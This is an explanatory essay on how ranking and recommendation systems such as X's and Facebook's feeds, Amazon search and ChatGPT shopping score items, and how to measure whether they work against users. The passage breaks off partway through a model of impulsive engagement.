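# Whether ranking and recommendation systems work against their users, and how to tell

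## How ranking systems work, and what it means for one to work against its users

A ranking system is software that scores items for a person and decides which ones that person sees and in what order. Social feeds, search engines, online shops, streaming services and AI assistants all use one. The term covers both search, which responds to a query, and recommendation systems, which suggest items without being asked. These systems exist because there are far more items than a screen can show. A shop may carry millions of products, while a phone shows four or five at a time. One of the earliest, a program called Grundy that Elaine Rich wrote in 1979, suggested books by asking readers about themselves and sorting those readers into types. Most later systems instead learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. Much of the dispute over whether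 they serve their users stems from this use of behaviour in place of what people say about themselves.

### From millions of items to one screen

Scoring every item carefully on every visit would take too long, so large systems narrow the choices in stages. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how they reduce millions or billions of items to the few tens that the user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, describes much the same sequence and was written partly by people who build such systems, including staff of Meta, Google and Spotify.

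A fast, rough model first gathers candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, such as whether she would click, reply, buy or keep watching. The system combines those predictions into a single score and sorts by it. Finally, it adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen. *All Roads Lead to Rome* notes that the first step often ignores context to save time. An item dropped at that step never gets a full score, and someone who studies only the final order cannot tell that it was ever available.

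The For You feed on the social network X is a convenient example because X has published code for it, in a release that PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported in January 2026. In the notes to a May update, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a similarity search finds elsewhere on the network. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then predicts the probability of fifteen responses, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

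score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

Each P is the predicted probability of a response, and each w is a weight that sets how much that response counts. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a calm post and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, and a 4 percent chance of liking an angry post and a 5 percent chance of replying to it. If a like and a reply each count 1, the calm post leads 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counts 5, the angry post leads 0.29 to 0.15, although the predictions are the same. X's notes give the signs of the weights but not their sizes. After scoring, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and a separate module places the ads.

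Facebook's feed differs from this more in its numbers than in its design. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a light model that selects about 500 posts for full scoring, after which the system tries to balance the mix of videos, photos and links. Meta counts more than 100 prediction models in the feed. Most predict what the user will do, but at least one predicts the user's opinion of whether a post is "worth your time", which Meta also asks people in surveys. After scoring posts from friends and followed pages, the system adds recommended posts from strangers, and then ads.

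A shop's search engine ranks products partly by the shopper's query. In *Exploring Query Understanding for Amazon Product Search*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), members of Amazon's search team, found that over 80 percent of searches there have fewer than six words. Software first splits a query such as "red shoes" into a colour and a product type, which helps keep blue shoes out of the results. Ranking models then use past clicks and purchases. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) lists four kinds of feedback that shop search can learn from: clicks, additions to the cart, orders and revenue. An order is evidence of what the shopper wanted, but revenue also measures what the shop earned.

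Shops adjust the result too. For each product, Amazon puts one offer in a prominent spot, the Featured Offer, where shoppers can easily add it to their basket. According to *Amazon’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, a post on the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's blog, Amazon withholds that spot from an offer when a competing store sells the product for less. Amazon's lawyers present the rule as protection against high prices. But it also gives sellers a reason not to charge less elsewhere than on Amazon, so we can't tell from the rule alone whose interest it serves.

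An AI assistant that recommends products goes through similar steps, though they are harder to see. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes how ChatGPT draws candidates from product data supplied by merchants and other firms, together with text that the model generates before it searches. ChatGPT then assesses products by their relevance to the user's request instead of predicting clicks. A stated budget of $30 makes price count for more, and a remembered dislike can remove an item. Once the user picks a product, ChatGPT orders the merchants by factors such as price, availability, quality and whether the merchant makes the item. OpenAI publishes no formula for any of this. It states that the product results are not ads and that its partnerships do not influence them, but an outsider would have to test these claims about its conduct.

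### Who has a stake

The owner of a ranking system, meaning the company or person who controls it, is one of several parties with something to gain from the order of the list. Advertisers pay for a place in it, sellers want buyers, and the creators of the posts, songs and videos want an audience. Stray and colleagues also include people who never use the system but are affected by it, such as the neighbours of those who get their news from it.

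One company can hold several of these roles. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), a filing under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, describes a store that the company runs, where it sells its own goods alongside those of independent sellers and also sells advertising. Conflict is not inevitable. A seller of good running shoes and a shopper who needs a pair want the same result at the top, and a subscription service, as Stray and colleagues point out, has to keep its subscribers. Interests conflict when the best item for the user and the most profitable item for someone else compete for the same position.

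### What "against" means

A ranking system works against a user when it leaves that user worse off, by a stated measure of the user's interest, than a feasible alternative ranking would. Write M(u, R) for the value of the measure M for user u under ranking R. Then R works against u, compared with an alternative R′, if

M(u, R) < M(u, R′).

A claim that a ranking system works against its users has to state the measure used, because different measures can give different results. For example, a feed can increase the time a person spends on it while lowering her opinion of that time. The claim also has to compare the system with an alternative the owner could actually run, such as showing the newest posts first or using the same system with different weights. Every ranking does worse than a perfect one, so a comparison with perfection would count every system as working against its users.

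The definition is comparative, so a feed can do someone good on the whole and still work against her if another order of the same posts would do her more good. A miserable evening online is no evidence against the ranking if no other order would have improved it. Anyone free to choose both M and R′ will eventually find a pair that makes a system look bad, and an owner with the same freedom can find one that makes it look good. To prevent this, evaluators should fix both before looking at the results and claim nothing beyond that pair.

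Ordinary mistakes also leave users worse off than a feasible alternative would, but it would be odd to say that a system works against someone whenever it returns a faulty search result. Whether a system works against its users therefore depends partly on what caused the loss.

### Four routes to the same result

A ranking system's objective, the quantity its builders set it to maximize, may differ from the user's interest. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how people name an outcome they want, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust the ranking. The ranking will not account for anything the metric misses. Stray and colleagues give the example of a person with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos, and suppose that these videos harm her. A system that maximizes watch time will still rank them high, and better predictions of what she will watch will increase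 the harm.

A system may also gain by changing what its users want. Suppose a video service learns from months of viewing rather than single clicks, and people who acquire a taste for gossip series return more reliably than people who like cooking. The service could then score better by showing cooking fans a little gossip each day than by keeping to cooking videos. A change in what someone wants that is caused by the system's own choices is called preference shift. It isn't always harmful, since people can learn to like jazz this way, but it is hard to judge because users may evaluate the change differently before and after it happens.

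In other cases the owner adjusts the ranking in its own favour. Copenhagen Economics' *Self preferencing in digital markets* (2026), a consultancy's note, reports that Turkey's competition authority fined the online marketplace Trendyol 61.3 million lira in July 2023. The authority found that Trendyol had favoured its own-brand products by intervening in its ranking algorithm and by using data from independent sellers. Favouring one's own products in a ranking is usually called self-preferencing. The benefit need not be money. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, mentions accusations that Elon Musk raised his own reach on X. The institute does not present them as proven and doubts that the published code can settle them.

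Finally, outsiders can manipulate the ranking. ChatGPT summarizes product reviews from public websites, and OpenAI states that it does not verify them. A seller who plants fifty false reviews could therefore hope to see their praise repeated in the summary beside the product. Such manipulation may harm the system's owner as well as its users. Meta deliberately publishes less about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts, to make abuse harder, but this also gives honest investigators less information.

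Plain error differs from these four routes because greater accuracy would fix it. Luo and colleagues describe shoppers who search for "iPhone" and end up buying an accessory. Training on those purchases then leads the ranking model to misinterpret the search term. OpenAI gives a milder example, in which an assistant leaves out clown costumes for a dog when the user would have been open to them. Nobody dependably profits from such mistakes, and correcting them would serve both the system's owner and its users. Greater accuracy alone would not fix the four routes, because a system designed to get clicks would still rank items to get clicks even if it predicted them perfectly.

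Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a system treats groups of people. Testing for it means comparing groups under one ranking, whereas testing whether a system works against a user means comparing two rankings for the same user. Stray and colleagues observe that if older users read more slowly, time spent on an article overstates how satisfied they are, so a ranking that relies on it will misjudge them more than it misjudges younger users. A feed might harm every group equally and still pass many fairness tests, or it might help one group more than another while leaving both better off than a newest-first feed would. A system can also be biased and work against its users at once, as when a poor objective harms mostly one group.

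None of the four routes requires the software to intend harm, and a program that sorts posts by a weighted sum has no intentions. People may have them, as the seller with the fake reviews does, but an owner can also tilt a list without deciding to, by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise revenue. This mostly makes an investigator's job easier, because the question becomes how the ranking affects its users compared with an alternative, which can be measured.

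### How studies report an effect

Measuring a ranking's effects usually means comparing groups of people who saw different rankings. If users choose their own group, the comparison can mislead, because those who switch to a newest-first feed may have been unhappier already. Random assignment avoids this by leaving the choice of ranking to chance, so that any other differences between the groups are due to luck, including differences in traits nobody recorded. Companies call this kind of experiment an A/B test.

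Studies report changes in a share in percentage points. Luo and colleagues tested a step that takes questions typed into Amazon's search box and rewrites them as keywords. For single questions, the share of irrelevant products among the top sixteen results fell from 24.03 to 5.81 percent, a drop of about 18 percentage points, or a relative drop of 76 percent. Relative figures sound impressive when the starting share is small. A rise from 2 to 3 percent, for example, is one percentage point but a 50 percent increase.

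Scales for happiness or political hostility have no natural unit, so researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If satisfaction on a ten-point scale has an SD of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, a shift she would probably not notice but that may still matter across a hundred million users.

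Because chance never balances groups perfectly, a careful study also gives a confidence interval. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 of its 95 percent intervals would contain the true effect. An estimate of 0.10 SD with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18 is evidence of some effect, possibly a tiny one. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25, the same estimate is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a sizeable benefit, though people often misread such a result as proof of no effect. The width of the interval depends mainly on how many people are studied. For a simple comparison of two groups of n people each, the 95 percent margin on either side of the estimate is roughly 1.96 × √(2/n) SD. That is about 0.09 SD with 1,000 people in each group and 0.03 SD with 10,000, so a study with 1,000 people per group will usually fail to detect a real effect of 0.05 SD. All of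 these figures describe average effects, and a ranking that helps most people slightly and hurts a few badly can have an average effect of zero.

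## Choosing a measure of the user's interest and a baseline

Someone who spends an hour on short videos every night might rate most of them as good, regret the hour each morning, and still ask for $50 to give up the app for a month. Her ratings and the $50 suggest that the app is good for her, but her regret suggests the opposite. All three answers can be accurate, so a better survey would not remove the disagreement. An investigator therefore has to know how each possible measure M and each alternative ranking R′ can mislead.

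### What to measure

Behaviour is the easiest measure to collect, since the system records it anyway. It may also be better evidence than what people say, because they often can't explain their tastes. Economists call a want inferred from an action a revealed preference. But people click before they have seen the item, so a click mostly reflects what the headline promised, and a count of replies barely distinguishes angry ones from delighted ones. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, a proposal for software that suggests places to go, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) add that people give in to temptation, settle for a tolerable option when they have too much to think about, and keep old habits after better options appear. Actions are better evidence when they take effort and come after the person has used the item, as when a buyer returns a sofa.

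Ratings of single items avoid mistaking anger for approval, because someone can reply furiously to a post and still say that it wasn't worth her time. But few people rate anything, and those who do may not resemble the rest. Some people also give ratings that flatter themselves, as when a viewer gives five stars to a documentary she switched off after ten minutes. Item ratings also don't measure whether the whole evening was well spent. Someone may find each of forty videos worth thirty seconds and still wish she had stopped after the tenth.

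An investigator who takes a high average rating as proof of benefit may also overlook the people who lose out. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned more when they got products that suited them. Average ratings raised earnings when everyone had the same tastes. When tastes differed, average ratings left overall earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favour.

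Regret can reveal what ratings in the moment miss. The usual method is to ask people the next day whether they are glad they spent the time or made the purchase. Their answers can overstate regret, because by then they are tired and the fun is over, and because they may think they ought to feel it. Reported regret is stronger evidence if the person would change something, for instance by accepting a limit on tonight's viewing.

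An investigator can instead ask people beforehand what they want from a feed, perhaps more local news and fewer celebrity quarrels, and then count how much of what they see fits. This lets users set the standard themselves, when nothing is tempting them, but it also draws the most flattering answers of any method. Raters then have to decide whether each post counts as "informative" or "kind", and they will disagree. People also don't list everything they value. Hardly anyone would think to mention silly jokes, even if one turned out to be the best part of their day. Surveys of people using real feeds face all of these problems.

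Researchers can compare very different benefits by measuring them in money. They ask what people would pay for a service or what they would accept to give it up. For purchases, they estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what she did pay. A shopper who would have paid $80 for a lamp and gets it for $60 has a surplus of $20. But adding up dollars gives more weight to rich users' wishes, because an extra $20 matters less to them. It can also overstate an app's benefit, because a person who struggles to stop using the app may demand a high price for stopping, so researchers study self-control separately.

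Sleep, depression and school marks matter whatever a person thinks of her feed, and she cannot easily improve her results on them by convincing herself that she is doing well. However, the order of posts is only one small influence on health among many. If its effect is a few hundredths of a standard deviation (SD), an experiment that measures it with a margin of error of 0.02 SD needs roughly 19,000 people in each group. People also want things other than health. A nurse who stays up to watch her team play on another continent loses sleep, but she may still have made a good choice.

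Every measure has weaknesses, so a sensible investigator picks the one closest to the suspected harm and adds another with different weaknesses. For a shop, these might be prices paid and products returned, and for a feed, time spent and next-day regret. If people use a feed less and also regret it less, it is hard to attribute both results to people giving answers that make them look good.

### Compared with what

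Suppose a user follows nine friends and one news outlet. Each friend posts once a day and the outlet posts 51 times, spread evenly through the day. She reads 20 posts a day and uses the feed to keep up with her friends, so the measure is how many of her friends' posts she sees. Her current feed, which also contains videos from strangers, shows her five of those posts.

| Alternative ordering | Friends' posts among 20 | Current feed (5) by comparison |
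|---|---|---|
| Most popular posts on the network | 0 | 5 more |
| Newest first, followed accounts only | 3 | 2 more |
| Random order, followed accounts only | 3 on average | 2 more |
| Last year's version of the feed | 8 | 3 fewer |

A feed might show a user more of her friends than a newest-first list would but fewer than it did a year ago, so its owner could truthfully cite the first comparison and a critic the second.

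Newest-first is a ranking rule, though people often treat it as the absence of an algorithm. It favours recent posts, and therefore accounts that post often. In the example, the outlet fills 17 of the 20 places because it posts so frequently, and it would fill about 18 if it doubled its output. The rule also favours anyone who posts shortly before the user opens the app. Its advantages are that an owner can easily run it, an outsider can reproduce it, and it needs no predictions about the user.

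Limiting a feed to followed accounts changes which posts can appear, while sorting it newest-first changes their order. An experiment that replaces a feed full of strangers' videos with a newest-first list of friends' posts makes both changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered. Comparing ranked and newest-first order on posts from the same followed accounts isolates the effect of order. Even then, the system may have influenced which accounts the user follows by suggesting some of them.

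A list of the most popular items is the natural baseline for a shop, because the shop can show it to customers it knows nothing about. Comparing personalized results with this list shows how much knowing the individual adds. The list is easy to beat when users have unusual tastes, and an item's popularity depends partly on where earlier rankings placed it.

Random order is an even easier baseline to beat. It is mainly useful for measuring the effect of position alone, since good items no longer cluster at the top. The UK government's *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* used random rankings as one comparison and consumer-focused algorithms as another. Using both is useful because a system that beats random order may still serve shoppers much worse than one designed for them.

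Companies usually compare a new version with the one before it. They can use this comparison to decide whether to launch the change, but it can hide a long decline. Suppose ten updates in a row would each lower satisfaction by 0.02 SD. A test with 10,000 people in each group will miss a drop that small about seven times in ten. If the company catches three of the updates and launches the other seven, satisfaction still falls by 0.14 SD in total. To detect that loss, the company would have to keep some users on the original version throughout.

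A baseline can also hide inside a measure. Uğurel and Yabe define the value of an outing as the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there, and propose two tests for a recommendation. One requires a high enough probability that the value is not negative, which compares the outing with staying at home. The other limits expected regret, where

regret = value of the best option − value of the recommended option.

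Suppose a restaurant across town offers 10 units of enjoyment for 6 units of travel, and a nearby café offers 7 for 1. The restaurant leaves the diner 4 units better off than staying at home and 2 worse off than the café. Uğurel and Yabe describe the best option as the one the user would have chosen independently, but their formula uses the best of all available options. That standard is much harder to meet, since the diner might never have found the café on her own. They tested the idea only on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe the outing a real person didn't take.

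### The case that ranking serves users

The strongest evidence in favour of ranking comes from shops, where purchases and returns are usable measures of the user's interest. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment in which each view of a recommended product page replaced 0.63 views of category pages and 0.14 views of keyword search pages. The recommendations created a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8 percent of sales. The retailer received two-thirds of it as extra revenue, and shoppers got the rest, nearly $19,000, through lower prices.

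Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied whether shoppers still benefit from personalized rankings when the retailer also considers its own profit. In a large randomized experiment, an online retailer showed some shoppers personalized rankings and showed the rest the same list of bestsellers. Personalization led people to search and buy more, but that alone could mean the retailer had become better at selling. The researchers therefore estimated how much shoppers valued what they found, using a statistical model of how they search, and inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The rankings gave some weight to profitability, but consumer surplus still rose substantially.

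This is a strong result for the defenders of ranking, because it shows that a list weighted toward profit can still be good for shoppers. Donnelly and his co-authors suggest that a retailer that wants customers to come back may do best over time by showing them what suits them. But *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* measures the gain against a bestseller list. A personalized ranking with no weight on profit might have served shoppers better still, and compared with that alternative the same system could be working against them. The surplus is also estimated from searches and purchases, so it has the weaknesses of any evidence based on behaviour.

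Returns and repeat purchases are less open to that worry. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes an experiment at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, that covered 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. The experiment randomly showed some shoppers rankings based on their browsing and showed others bestsellers. Those with personalized rankings were 10 percent less likely to return what they bought and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from small and niche sellers were also 15 percent more likely to appear near the top. Zuber works for Wayfair, and people may have bought furniture differently during the pandemic. Even so, a drop in returns is hard to read as a sign of manipulation. The length of the experiment also matters. Korganbekova and Zuber point out that a similar test at the Chinese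 retailer Alibaba ran for seven hours, far too short to reveal long-term consequences.

Films are harder to judge than furniture, because viewers can't return a film they regret watching. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations objected to the whole debate on similar grounds, in an online discussion of why such systems are not "aligned" with their users, meaning built to act in their interest. The engineer said that nobody had explained how to measure alignment, and that without a measure nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement. In the engineer's view, people would certainly prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but few rate what they watch, and they say they want uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows. If a service followed their stated wishes and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear what the service should conclude. The engineer also argued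 that because Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than hours viewed, it departs from people's wishes only if their own spending does.

The engineer is right that critics should provide a measure, but the lack of an agreed one doesn't show that the current ranking is good. Beating a random list is a very weak test. Subscriptions don't settle the question either, because people decide whether to subscribe based on the whole service and its price. A viewer who loves the catalogue but resents the order in which it appears can go on paying because she has no way to cancel the order alone. Another participant in the discussion, who had been trying to switch off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than this person wanted, proposed as a minimum standard that the user should be better off than if the system didn't exist.

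### When people use a product they would rather nobody had

Economists have tested a similar standard on whole social networks. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people who use TikTok and Instagram benefit from the platforms' existence. Continued use doesn't settle this, although economists would normally take it as a sign of benefit. A student may use TikTok mainly because everyone around her does and she would feel left out otherwise. Her use then shows that she prefers joining to being the only one outside, but not whether she would be happier if nobody had the app.

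The researchers recruited American college students in the summer of 2023. The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers first measured how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. She chose between keeping the account and taking a sum of money, and each answer narrowed the range for her price until it was $20 wide. If the researchers selected her, a computer would draw an offer, and she would get the full offer as long as she had accepted a smaller amount. She had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than she wanted could not raise the offer and might lose her a deal she would have liked.

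She then named her price for leaving if the researchers had also asked all other participating students at her university to leave for payment. Finally, she chose whether all participating students, herself included, would deactivate or nobody would. In this last choice, she could also give up as much as $200 to make the shutdown happen. The researchers promised to carry out one of the group versions at any university where they recruited more than two-thirds of the students. In the version where one student decided for all, they would pick that student at random. If she went back to the app early, the shutdown would end for everybody and she would get nothing.

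| Who deactivates for four weeks | Average price, TikTok users | Average price, Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | $55 | $47 |
| The student, with the others asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students, by her decision | −$24 | −$6 |

A negative price for the shutdown means that users would on average pay for it. Let U₁ be the value of using the app while others use it and U₀ the value of staying off it while others use it, both relative to a campus without the app, which counts as zero. The price for quitting the app alone is U₁ − U₀, and the price for shutting it down for everyone is U₁. For TikTok, U₁ is −24 and U₁ − U₀ is 55, so U₀ is −79. On these averages, students lose by using TikTok but would lose far more by being the only ones without it. Both prices measure value in money, so TikTok appears as a benefit or a harm depending only on the baseline.

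Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user valued Instagram at $10. Map app users who were asked the same questions still put a large positive value on the apps when the shutdown would affect everyone. This makes it less likely that the negative values came from the students' general dislike of technology companies or from the wording of the questions.

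The study has weaknesses. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39 percent of those who refused would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The researchers never reached two-thirds of the students at any university, so no mass shutdown took place, and they concede that their instructions came close to deception. On average, students put the chance of an Instagram shutdown at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative values.

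*Product market traps in social media*, a policy summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), argues that their findings support rules against design features that make life harder for people without an account. Those features are separate from ranking, which the experiment did not test. It compared a platform with no platform, and students might dread missing out just as much on a TikTok that showed the newest posts first. The experiment does weaken the inference that continued use of a product shows people benefit from it, at least where the product's value depends on who else has it, which is truer of a social network than of Netflix. The same method could test a ranking directly, by asking students how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have everyone on campus switch to a different one.

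## Finding out what the system is built to maximize

After choosing a measure of the user's interest and a baseline, an investigator can look at what the owner has set the software to maximize. The scoring formula may not show the whole objective, because staff keep or discard changes to it based on a company-wide figure such as daily visits. Suppose a company raises the weight on replies because a test found that people who get replies come back more often. The company wants visits and will lower the weight once replies stop bringing them, but anyone who reads only the formula will conclude that it wants replies.

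### Where owners disclose the objective

Published code is the most exact source. It can show which responses the system predicts and how it adds them up, but it usually comes without the users' data or the metric staff use to judge changes. Twitter (now X) released its code in 2023, but *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that key parameters and the model's learned weights were missing. Learned weights are the numbers inside the prediction model. They are different from the few weights in the scoring formula, which Twitter published in an accompanying text file. With the formula alone, an investigator can tell how much a predicted reply counts, but not which posts the model expects a given person to reply to.

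European law requires less detail from many more companies. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. They don't have to disclose the weights. A platform could write that it considers how likely someone is to comment, because comments show interest, without revealing whether a comment counts twice as much as a like or thirty times as much. Under Article 40, regulators can ask the largest platforms to explain how their systems work and how they test them, but the explanations go to the regulators, not the public.

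Engineers are often more open in papers for other engineers. In a 2016 paper on YouTube, Covington, Adams and Sargin of Google explained that ranking videos by predicted clicks tends to promote clickbait, so YouTube ranked them by a simple function of expected watch time. They wrote that staff kept adjusting the objective in response to live tests. The paper leaves out the exact function, and the design is ten years old and may no longer be in use. Companies also choose which projects to write about.

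Internal documents are the most likely source for the metric that staff ultimately want to raise. In December 2021, the New York Times described a TikTok document that gave the company's ultimate goal as adding daily active users, and listed retention and time spent as the metrics to improve to get there. The document also contained a simplified scoring formula, similar to X's, that combined predicted likes, comments and playing time. Trials can reveal similar details. In the American antitrust case against Google, testimony in 2023 described Navboost, a system that uses about 13 months of searchers' clicks to help rank web pages. But leakers and lawyers pick the documents that help their case. A memo may also record one team's opinion or a rejected proposal, so it is much stronger evidence if another document confirms that the company made the change it describes.

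### Scoring two posts

Twitter's 2023 file is out of date but still a useful example because it gives actual numbers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. PostEverywhere, which sells a post-scheduling tool, gives the same numbers and adds 75 for a reply that the post's author responds to, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. In the NYU center's analysis, a reply is worth 27 reposts instead of 13.5. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it, which may explain the difference.

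Suppose the system has to choose between a friend's holiday photo, which people mostly like, and an insulting political post, which people mostly answer angrily. The probabilities below are invented. The 2026 weights come from a later release by X.

| Response | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | Probability, photo | Probability, insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 3% |
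| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | none reported | 0 | 0.5% |
| Negative feedback ("not interested") | −74 | −43.2 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0 | 0.01% |

With the 2023 weights, the scores are:

photo = 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.005 − 74 × 0.0005 = 0.14

insulting post = 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.05 + 75 × 0.005 − 74 × 0.003 − 369 × 0.0001 = 0.82

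The insulting post scores almost six times as high as the photo, although the user is nearly seven times as likely to like the photo. The insulting post's two reply terms alone add 1.05 to its score, even though most of the replies are angry.

The negative weights give users some protection. The insulting post would lose if the chance of negative feedback rose from 0.3 percent to just over 1.2 percent. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomes the high weight on such feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. That helps only the people who do it, and someone enjoying a quarrel probably won't.

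### What X has published since

X's weights are public again, after a release in early 2026 that left them out. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that the release let people trace the feed's structure but left it unclear exactly how the algorithm evaluates content. X's notes from May showed only whether each weight was positive or negative. On 13 August 2026, X added the values it uses. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Besides the values in the table, they include 20 for copying a post's link to share it, 4 for following the author and −58.8 for muting the author.

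With these weights, the photo and the insulting post nearly tie, at 0.11 and 0.12. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the code, counts roughly sixty predictions in the new formula, many of which the table leaves out. One of those omitted is reading time, weighted at 0.004 per predicted second. At that weight, 30 predicted seconds of reading would add 0.12, about as much as either post's whole score, although the system may rescale the prediction first.

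The order also depends on what the system does after adding up the score. According to the same blog post, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If the insulting post came from a stranger, its score would drop to 0.09 and it would rank below the friend's photo. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other, which could raise the photo's score to 0.19. Later steps spread out similar posts and move some posts so that ads appear next to suitable content.

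X has kept changing the weights. Around the start of December 2026, Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model's help, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps and that a like now counted 0.708. If the other weights in the table stayed the same, the photo now outscores the other post, 0.15 to 0.09, which reverses their order in August even though the user's predicted behaviour is the same. Mick's figures are one person's reading, but anyone can check them against the public code. An investigator who wants to explain what someone saw in August therefore needs the weights from August.

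To judge how much a response matters, an investigator has to multiply its weight by its usual probability. After the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will respond, not the number of people who have already responded. Antipov adds that the predicted chance of a report is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a post has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 0.005 percent chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report subtracts only about 0.012.

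Publishing the weights doesn't prove that the live feed uses them. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told the news site TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Doing so shows them only how the published ranker handles a given input. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live ranker matches the published one, according to *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site TechNews. Mick also found a gap in the public code. X labels posts that fish for replies and says they lose their reply points, but the code lacks the final switch that would apply this penalty. Mick thinks X has turned it on, but can't confirm it.

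### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that contact with friends and family does people more good than passively watching videos, and he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in September 2021, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the two people were connected.

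Facebook's own researchers later warned of harmful side effects, particularly in politics and news. They wrote that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts now did better. One party in Poland estimated that the change had pushed the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. That estimate is weak evidence by itself, because parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their own tone. Facebook responded that a ranking change had not caused the world's political divisions. That is surely true, but the narrower charge was that the formula rewarded angry posts, and Facebook's response didn't address it.

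Facebook's change to the weight of the angry reaction provides better evidence. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that the company's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook lowered the reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they used the site as much as before. This doesn't establish that users were happier, but it suggests that the weight had been making the feed worse by the company's own standards, apparently without increasing activity.

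### A model with an impulsive and a reflective side

Zuckerberg may have been sincere in 2018. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) explains how a well-meaning owner can still fail its users. The owner in their mathematical model wants users to benefit as much as possible but can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which wants the next item now, and a reflective side, which compares that item with other uses of her time.

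The model describes content by three properties. Value is what the user's reflective side gets from an item. Span is how long further items stay worthwhile before the user has had enough. Moreishness is how strongly the content keeps the impulsive side going. The term comes from "moreish", a British word for food that makes people want another bite.

The idea can be worked through in a simplified version. Each worthwhile item gives the user value v, and each item costs her c, the worth of whatever else she could have done with the time. After a worthwhile item, there is a probability q that the next one will be worthwhile too. Otherwise she has had enough, later items are worth nothing to her, and her reflective side wants to stop. But each time she tries to stop, there is a probability p that impulse keeps her there for one more item. On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) worthwhile items followed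 by p/(1 − p) worthless ones, so

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

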